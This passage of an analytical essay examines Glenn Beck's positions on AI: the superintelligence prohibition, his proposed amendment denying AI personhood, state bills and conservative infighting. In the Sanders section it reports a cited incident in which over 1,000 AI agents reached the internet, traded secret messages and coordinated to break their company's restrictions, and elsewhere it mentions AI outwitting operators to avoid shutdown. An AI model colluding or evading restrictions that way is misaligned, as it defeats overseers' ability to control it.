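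Tegmark replied that lobbyists for the AI companies want people to think the technology is unstoppable, and he offered human cloning as a counterexample. He argued that somebody could have made a fortune from cloning, but people feared losing control of their species, and the stigma became so strong that it didn't happen. Beck recalled that someone in China had done it. Tegmark agreed and said the Chinese government had jailed the man. They were almost certainly thinking of He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. He was sentenced to three years in prison, but he hadn't cloned anyone. The case supports Tegmark's claim that the Chinese government will punish a scientist for this kind of experiment. But the stigma didn't deter He Jiankui, and jailing the creator of a superintelligence would do little good if nobody could switch it off.

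Human cloning shows that people sometimes leave a profitable technology alone, but it was a fairly easy case because a clone takes about twenty years to grow up and gives its maker no lead over rivals. AI companies can sell each improvement on the way to superintelligence.

Tegmark distinguished the race with China for economic and military dominance, which countries run with tools they can control, from a "suicide race" to build something that would take power from both countries. He thought the two governments could avoid the suicide race without trusting each other. The Americans and Soviets avoided nuclear war, he said, because each side knew it would be suicide and knew that the other side knew this too. Beck agreed that China's leaders are "control freaks" who would not want to hand over their country.

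The Cold War comparison is weaker than it sounds. The superpowers never fired their missiles at each other, but they built tens of thousands of warheads, and the Statement is about whether to build superintelligence. Both sides also knew what a warhead would do, while experts disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. A government has a reason to race if it expects to control one, or if it thinks its rival expects to.

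There is some evidence for cooperation. Harris, who also signed, said that China's president Xi Jinping had personally asked Joe Biden for an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. Both sides probably gave up little by making that promise. In September 2026 President Trump complained of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only helps China (Weiss 2026, *Trump*), and he wanted strong American leadership to win the AI race. He does not seem to have adopted Tegmark's distinction.

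Tegmark's worst mistake was a figure he gave when comparing AI with medicine. He said that drug companies could once sell anything they liked in supermarkets, until thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave pregnant women for morning sickness, caused "over 100,000 American babies" to be born without arms or legs, and public anger led to safety standards. The transcript has errors, including "a town called Solidify" for thalidomide, but the figure isn't one of them, because Blaze Media (2025) repeated it in a write-up, without the word "American".

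Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the American total at an estimated 17 births and the worldwide total at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Tegmark's number was nearly 6,000 times too high for the United States and perhaps ten times too high for the world. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), no company marketed the drug in America. The law already required the manufacturer to prove it was safe, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it on the evidence she had. "The law did work in this case," the agency's historian John Swann told The World (2013). The near disaster helped pass a stricter drug law in 1962.

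The true story supports Tegmark's argument better than the one he told. In his version, Americans acted only after a catastrophe, but a catastrophe with superintelligence might leave no chance to act afterward. In reality, a rule requiring proof of safety in advance held up under heavy commercial pressure. It didn't stop doctors from handing out investigational samples, though, and these caused some of the American cases. A rule that covered only the public release of an AI would leave a similar gap, because a company could still run the system internally. The Statement would close that gap by prohibiting development altogether, whereas drug law lets companies make and test new compounds under supervision.

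Tegmark's last argument was that less than 5 percent of Americans want a race to superintelligence. The figure comes from a survey for his institute. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 2,000 adults answered online between September 29 and October 5, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Five percent of them supported the status quo of unregulated development, which is not the same as wanting a race. Somebody who wants America to reach superintelligence before China, but under strict federal rules, wants a race and would not be in the 5 percent. In the press release, Tegmark said that 95 percent don't want a race, which counts undecided people as opponents.

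Beck could have cited a stronger number from the same survey, in which 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is safe and controllable, or ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said never and 34 percent would wait for confirmation of safety, so nearly half of this group wants a stricter ban than the statement Beck signed calls for. Respondents also preferred oversight like that for pharmaceuticals to self-regulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute campaigns on this issue, and many respondents had probably given superhuman AI little thought beforehand, so the support may be weaker than it looks. It held up in a second survey the institute published in March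 2026, in which 69 percent of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

### Is the prohibition too vague?

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the Statement counterproductive, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball argued that any real policy behind the sentence would be much less pleasant to sign. He said that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but that such coordination would create an enforcement body whose power nobody could check. He also didn't see how safety research could continue if superintelligence were banned until researchers proved it safe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and described the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

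Tegmark answered that people demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that child labor laws are far easier to implement, and he was right. An inspector can see a child in a factory, but there is no agreed test for a system that is about to become superintelligent. A working law would have to use something measurable, such as the amount of computing used in training, and it would catch some harmless systems. But that is a reason to draft the law carefully. Krishnan's label is wrong, because the signatories are not asking to restrict ordinary AI. Other defenders pointed out that countries already ban dangerous technologies without creating an all-powerful global authority.

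Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers see a significant chance of human extinction. His description fits the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public buy-in, under which voters could block a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. Russell's allies do use the word "ban". The institute's newsletter had it in the headline, and Tegmark said in the press release that experts "want to ban it".

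### The personhood amendment

Beck's own proposal is about the legal status of AI. Blaze Media published the text of his "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood" on December 29, 2025. It has four clauses:

1. No AI system or "other nonhuman intelligence" is a person under the Constitution or under federal or state law, whatever its capabilities.
2. No such system may have legal personhood, civil rights, constitutional protections or standing to sue or be sued, or any privilege that belongs to human beings or to "human-created legal persons such as corporations".
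3. Congress and the states have "concurrent power" to enforce the ban. The Eighteenth Amendment, which prohibited alcohol, has the same phrase.
4. People may still use AI in commerce, science, education, defense and other lawful fields, as long as the use gives the AI no rights or legal status.

None of this would slow the development of AI. After ratification, a company could still build a superintelligence and give it to the military without violating the amendment.

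Beck wants the amendment because, he says, an AI with civil rights could vote and "no one can shut it down". Neither follows from legal personhood. Corporations are legal persons that own property, bring lawsuits and have some constitutional rights, including free speech, yet they cannot vote and states can dissolve them. Children have civil rights and cannot vote either. Lawmakers can grant rights one at a time, and Beck's fear applies only to an AI with something like full citizenship. It would be easier to defend the more modest worry that if an AI had a right to due process, its lawyers might demand a hearing before anyone switched it off, and the delay could be dangerous in an emergency.

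He also expects AI companies to campaign for these rights. It is hard to see why they would seek a right for their models not to be shut down, since they would lose control of their own products. They have more to gain from an AI that can take the blame for accidents. A superintelligence able to outwit its operators would not need legal protection to stay switched on, so the amendment would matter more for weaker systems whose users have grown fond of them.

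An AI could run a company by choosing suppliers, moving money and deciding whom to sue, while a human director signs whatever it produces. Under Beck's text the AI would have no rights, but the company would keep its property, its access to the courts and its freedom to spend money on politics, and the AI would direct how it used them. One judge might decide that this gives the AI a forbidden legal status, while another might see an ordinary company with good software. Beck leaves corporations alone and describes them as "human-created", but that description also fits AI. Requiring a named person to make and answer for a company's main decisions would do more to prevent an AI from exercising the company's rights.

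A person with a brain implant is an easier case, for now. Beck asks whether such a person is "now AI". Under his own amendment the answer is no, because it covers only nonhuman intelligence. Blaze's staff concede that the amendment doesn't address the merging of people and machines. But Beck never defines "nonhuman". If software someday did much of a person's thinking, or ran one of the backup minds that *Cowards* anticipated, officials would have to decide who still counted as human. Beck fears governments that sort people into categories, so he has good reason to add a sentence saying that no implant can reduce a person's rights.

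### What the states are doing

Several legislatures moved to deny AI personhood before Beck did. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine that have introduced or enacted such measures, beginning with Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

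| Measure | Stage | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Beck's amendment | Proposed December 2025 | Deny AI personhood and all rights, and leave corporations as they are |
| Utah H.B. 249 | Enacted 2024 | Stop courts and agencies from recognizing AI, land, water or plants as persons |
| Ohio H.B. 469 | Pending in June 2026 | Declare AI not conscious, and bar it from owning property or directly managing employees |
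| Missouri H.B. 1462 | Pending in June 2026 | Declare AI "non-sentient" for all purposes of state law |
| Minnesota S.F. 4114 | Introduced March 2026 | Ask voters to deny AI free-speech rights in the state constitution |
| Move to Amend's amendment | Introduced in Congress February 2025 | Reserve constitutional rights for human beings, so that corporations have none |

Fox News describes the Utah law, and BeInCrypto describes limits on property and management in Ohio, which would address part of the problem of the AI-run company. Move to Amend, a campaign against corporate constitutional rights, would go further and remove that company's constitutional claims, though the company could still own property under state law. Move to Amend (2026) also rejects constitutional rights for AI itself. The Minnesota proposal is closest to Beck's in form. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Minnesota considers banning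 free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* that critics say it might also restrict people who use AI to write their own speech. Beck's text carries less of that risk because it denies protection only to the AI and expressly allows people to use it.

Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's proposal, wants to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defense, as Evans (2025) put it in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. Blocking that defense is the best practical argument for such laws. Beck's amendment would only partly do so, because it would stop people from suing the AI but doesn't say who must pay instead.

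Beck's amendment does not mention consciousness, so it avoids a mistake in the Ohio and Missouri bills, which declare that AI is not conscious. Legislators can decide who may own property, but their vote has no effect on whether a machine is conscious. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the state laws expires or provides for scientific review, and it suggests that Oklahoma could have required lawmakers to renew its bill after ten years. Beck's amendment would be much harder to undo than a state law, because repealing it would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

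One reason to leave room for change is that the science may change. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade, although no current system is a strong candidate under any leading theory. That possibility supports protections against cruelty more than personhood. Animals have such protections without being legal persons. Lawmakers could probably pass similar laws for AI even under Beck's amendment, because these laws put duties on people.

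Some legal scholars argue on economic grounds that an AI agent able to hold money and be sued could compensate the people it harms and would have a reason to avoid causing harm. But the same status would let AI systems accumulate wealth legally, which is a serious objection if Beck is even partly right about where AI is heading. Requiring owners to buy insurance could compensate victims without that risk.

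*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article, finds the usual justifications incoherent when the same lawmakers deny personhood to AI but grant it to embryos and corporations. Beck could reply that embryos are human and that corporations exist for human convenience. He would then be defending a moral preference for human beings, which is probably what he means, and he wouldn't need his arguments about voting and shutdown.

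### Company rules, China and data centers

In March 2026 Beck endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles from a coalition that also includes Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the American Federation of Teachers. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that the members ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration repeats the Statement's prohibition and both its conditions, and rejects AI personhood. It also includes provisions that Beck's amendment lacks. Companies could not use AI to avoid liability, powerful systems would need an off-switch, and developers could not build systems that improve themselves autonomously or that would deserve personhood. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm could face criminal penalties.

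The 33 principles Beck endorsed call for extensive regulation, though he once said that rules could never keep up. Endorsing them all at once is weak evidence of what he thinks about each one, but those on superintelligence and personhood match what he says on air.

Three months later he rejected the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, Senator Sanders's plan to put half ownership of the biggest AI companies in a public fund. "Do not allow our government to get deeper in bed with these AI companies," he said, according to Blaze Media, and he cited secret government agreements during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) added that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. That objection fits well with a prohibition, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose a lot of money by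 ordering it to stop. But a prohibition also needs officials with the power to inspect laboratories and close projects, and Beck hasn't explained how he would give that power to a government he trusts so little. He also endorsed a declaration that calls for sharing AI's prosperity broadly, and his objection to Sanders's plan leaves open how he would do that.

In August 2026 Beck told listeners to "make sure that China doesn't control" how AI turns out. He can hold that view and still support the Statement if he accepts Tegmark's distinction, under which America competes in useful AI and both countries leave superintelligence alone. But he would have to say where useful AI ends and superintelligence begins. "Beat China" is also the main argument of people who oppose any prohibition.

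His other advice was that towns should bargain hard with companies that want to build data centers. He said in the same Blaze Media write-up that towns could say no, or "no unless" the company ended their property taxes or paid for 20 percent of everybody's electricity, and that they should negotiate in public. This is sensible advice about who gets the money, but it doesn't limit what the company trains in the building, and a town that has stopped collecting property tax will not welcome a law that shuts the building down. Steve Deace, another host on Beck's network, wants to pause construction altogether, according to Blaze Media's *Why America must PAUSE AI data centers before it's too late* (2026). A pause would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI, while Beck's plan would hold back neither unless enough towns said no.

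## Where does Beck stand among the American right's AI sceptics?

Deace and Beck are on the same network but disagree about data centers, and conservatives elsewhere are just as divided over AI. Bannon told Mitchell (2026), for *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that the argument was "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". Beck sides with the critics on superintelligence and mostly with the White House on data centers, and he seems to have stayed out of the other big fights.

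### The two sides

The accelerationists hold most of the power. David Sacks, an investor, was President Trump's AI czar until early 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Playbook Deep Dive (2026) describes his philosophy as "let them cook", the view that America will win the global AI race if companies move fast and regulators mostly leave them alone. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who dismissed the Statement on Superintelligence as a "Stop AI" letter, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm has backed Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC that opposes strict rules on AI.

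Sacks also thinks campaigners created much of the public's fear. He blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and says that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, reshaped the American debate. His evidence, as Fortune (2025) reported, is polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent of Americans. The polling shows that the two publics differ but not why, and the countries differ in many ways besides one foundation's grants. Sacks has since launched an AI super PAC.

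Several conservative commentators share Beck's worry about China. *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (Whitley, 2026) warns that panicky rules could hurt American innovation and strengthen foreign competitors. Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former FBI deputy director, called environmental complaints about data centers "an op" and asked whether Americans would let China use advanced AI to hack every bank in the country. His remarks appear in *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* (2026), a survey by the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters. The survey also quotes Matt Walsh of the Daily Wire, who asked what good winning the AI race would do if millions of people became poor and bureaucrats and technology companies gained new surveillance tools.

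The critics are a looser alliance. Populists such as Bannon want to protect jobs and resent the power of technology companies. Bannon thinks Trump has lost support among people in their twenties because AI is keeping them out of entry-level office and technical jobs. Trump's approval among young voters did fall sharply, but that alone doesn't show AI was the reason.

Family and religious groups base their scepticism on a view of human nature. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told Mitchell that people who think humans are entirely material and programmable will have a different idea of a good life from people who believe in a soul. Beck said something similar about transhumanism in 2013. His charge of idolatry is also common. Fortune (2026) reports that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of "false god".

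China hawks worry less about AI itself than about who gets it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has proposed banning American investment in Chinese AI and trade in AI technology with China, and he opposes selling China advanced chips. A China hawk can also want America to build AI faster, so this group is an uncertain ally for anyone who wants to prohibit superintelligence. Tim Estes, whose company uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the three groups make up "80% plus" of Trump's base. He gave no source for the figure, and the groups' members might not agree on any particular law.

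### Is Humans First a front?

Sacks has been especially harsh about Humans First, a group that wants the government to test AI. In March 2026 he called it "a censorship power play" in a post with more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. He was sharing an article by Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier. Musk passed it on and called it "troubling".

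Schachtel claims that effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible with its money, built the group to recruit conservatives. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* adds that institutions with no real conservative representation would write and enforce the safety standards. "Safety" could then mean protecting children one moment and suppressing inconvenient political speech the next.

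He is partly right about the group's origins. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). In March it was still bringing progressives and Trump supporters together in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize Trump's rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. Kremer said left and right work too differently to share an organization. She also said the group had become independent before she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who finances Open Philanthropy.

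The censorship charge is weaker. The letter Humans First sent to Trump in May is about AI that could help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, and testing for those abilities doesn't require anyone to judge political speech. Officials could still stretch a loosely written law, so Beck, who fears programmers' hidden politics, has good reason to want any testing law to list the dangers it covers.

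### Where Beck was during the main fights

The longest fight has been over preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws. In 2025 the House put a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation into Trump's "big, beautiful bill". CBN's *'AI Is a Different Beast. It's Not Human'* reported that 260 state lawmakers from both parties asked Congress to remove it, and the Senate did on July 1. After a second attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order on December 11 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. According to MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, the order also threatened states' federal broadband money.

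Sacks defended the order by saying that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had passed more than 100, which left companies with "a confusing patchwork". Tech Policy Press recorded him promising that the administration would not challenge child-safety laws. Bannon told Axios, in *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president.

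Beck has no known public statement on federal preemption of state AI laws. Justin Haskins, his co-author on *Dark Future*, opposed it in Blaze Media's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act hides a big, ugly AI betrayal*. Haskins's claim that a federal ban would be unconstitutional is too strong, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and AI companies sell their products across state lines. He had a better answer to the concern about a patchwork of state laws, which was that states already keep their business laws consistent through the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that each state adopts for itself. But most states took more than a decade to adopt the code, and AI changes much faster than commercial law did in the 1950s.

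The May 2026 letter asked Trump to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that more than 60 of his allies signed, including Bannon and Kremer. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reports that about three dozen of them were church leaders. News reports on the letter don't name Glenn Beck. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists a Jason Van Beek, who works for the Future of Life Institute.

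The signatories got much less than they wanted. Trump put off signing an AI order that month, reportedly after a call from Sacks, and in the version he signed on June 2 he only asked companies to give the government early access to new models. But on June 12 his administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which was far more forceful than the light regulation it had talked about.

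"If you are just against the data centers, I can't help you," Beck said on June 5. He asked listeners who didn't want one in their county how they would feel about their grandchildren living "under the thumb of an all-powerful AI that comes from China". Media Matters lists him among the supporters of AI and data centers, but notes that he signed a call for limits. It quotes Candace Owens, Tucker Carlson and Alex Jones, among other hosts, on the opposing side. Owens urged people to "cause an uproar" over data center plans in their towns.

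As in his advice to towns, Beck leaves out that the same data center could train the superintelligence he wants to prohibit. Even so, his argument is more serious than the claim by Kevin O'Leary, an investor with a planned data center in Utah, that China was funding his opponents. Media Matters (2026) noted that Fox Business corrected O'Leary's claim on air and that he admitted he had no evidence.

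On September 1, The Glenn Beck Program discussed the backlash to a recent post by Trump about data centers, and a guest named Jason said opinion was shifting toward building them. Trump argued for them that month too, saying they would bring jobs and lower taxes. "If I were a community, I would want the data center," he said in a *Washington Week* clip carried by the Illinois broadcaster WILL. Candidates seem to have read the public differently. In October, Reason's *Nobody wants to be the pro-tech candidate in this New York race* (2026) described a contest that could decide control of the House, in which neither party's candidate wanted to be seen as pro-tech. This is only one district, but candidates in close races have strong reasons to know what voters think.

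Two September events brought the critics together, and Beck doesn't appear to have taken part in either. In Dallas on September 9, Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, debated the technology investor Joe Lonsdale before a right-wing audience. Allen described data centers as an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. The immigration metaphor suited the audience but offers little guidance on how to contain software. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that the pro-AI side lost.

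Six days later Bannon and Senator Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the Future of Life Institute organized. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" every part of the AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party first (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). These plans could conflict, since China has less reason to sign a treaty with a country that is cutting it off. Beck leaned toward cooperation when he talked to Tegmark and has leaned toward competition since.

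### Sanders's ban and the range of opinion at Blaze

Earlier that month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, says the act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The announcement cites an incident in which over 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. One message read "We should obey collective". Beck's February warning against mistaking output for agency applies to the wording of that message, but it isn't a reason to dismiss what the agents did.

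Beck has no known position on this bill, though he might like some of it. It goes beyond the Statement he signed, whose prohibition is conditional. The bill's definition also includes systems that could easily be modified to "match or exceed" human capabilities, so it would cover some artificial general intelligence as well. The new agency would also give great power to a federal government he distrusts.

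Chapados (2026) wrote on Beck's site, in *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?*, that the bill might please AI critics but could turn out to be "a classic case of bloated leftism". Donald Kendal, who helped write *Dark Future*, had been friendlier to Sanders in Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*. He shared the senator's fears about jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies, but complained that Sanders had told Congress to act without saying how. Kendal wanted "nonnegotiable safeguards" for free speech and due process built into AI, though he was reluctant to call for new regulation. His proposal is about as vague as the one he criticized, because he didn't say who would make companies install the safeguards.

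Blaze Media has no single position on AI. Haskins defends state laws, while Deace asks for a pause on data centers. Its writers mostly agree on the dangers but disagree about how much government intervention they would accept to address them.

### Beck and Bannon

| | Bannon | Beck |
|---|---|---|
| Main fears | Lost jobs and rule by technology "oligarchs" | Loss of control, tyranny and pressure to merge with machines |
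| Demands of government | Mandatory testing and approval, and no AI technology for China | No superintelligence for now, and no legal personhood for AI |
| Treatment of Trump | Supports him and attacks his AI advisers | No known criticism of his AI policy |
| Length of record | Regular warnings about jobs since about 2025 | Interest since at least 2008, mostly alarmed since 2022 |

Beck and Bannon overlap more than the table suggests. Both signed the Statement and the Pro-Human Declaration. Beck talks about unemployment too, and Bannon has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Bannon's circle had also taken up the subject of transhumanism by 2023, when Allen's book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* came out.

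Beck has a longer record on AI than Bannon, but he publicly backed a prohibition only in October 2025, when Bannon did too. Since then Bannon has campaigned more actively, naming the officials he wants Trump to overrule and calling for government approval before AI systems are released. Beck has focused more on what superintelligence might do to people than on which official should stop it.

### Does his support help?

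When *Cowards* came out, LessWrong readers argued over whether Beck's endorsement would spread concern about AI or discredit it. He could reach religious conservatives who would never read a technical paper. But he could also make the subject look like another of his conspiracy theories, and his mistakes about AI are easy for opponents to attack.

The Future of Life Institute has since presented Glenn Beck as proof of how broad its coalition is. Beck's site makes the same point about the Statement, whose signatories range "from Glenn Beck to Yuval Noah Harari". The list is good evidence that concern about superintelligence crosses party lines, but it doesn't show whether the concern is correct.

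There is little evidence of how many people Beck persuades. Promotional copy for his program on a radio station's site says he has attracted "millions of viewers and listeners", but no independent count of his current audience is available.

Republican voters want more oversight than the White House has offered. A Future of Life Institute poll from May 2026 found that 79 percent of them favored government testing of AI models before release, according to Fortune. But testing is a much milder demand than prohibition, and the poll doesn't show where these voters got their opinion. Bannon, Carlson and Megyn Kelly have all warned about AI, and many voters have probably used a chatbot or worried about their own job.

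The fear that Beck would discredit the subject now looks exaggerated. In September 2026 Sean Hannity, another of the right's best-known radio hosts, interviewed Nate Soares about whether AI could escape human control, in The Sean Hannity Show's *The AI Point of No Return* (2026). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers *Cowards* had cited 14 years earlier. Beck's endorsement didn't keep those ideas off Hannity's show, though AI's progress since 2022 probably did far more than Beck to bring them there.

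Beck also doesn't fit well with Sacks's theory that donors paid for the right's alarm about AI. The warning in *Cowards* appeared years before Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk. The chapter borrowed its argument from a small community of researchers that the foundation later supported, so Schachtel could fairly say that the ideas came from outside the conservative movement. But a conservative publisher printed them in a bestselling author's book, apparently without being paid to.
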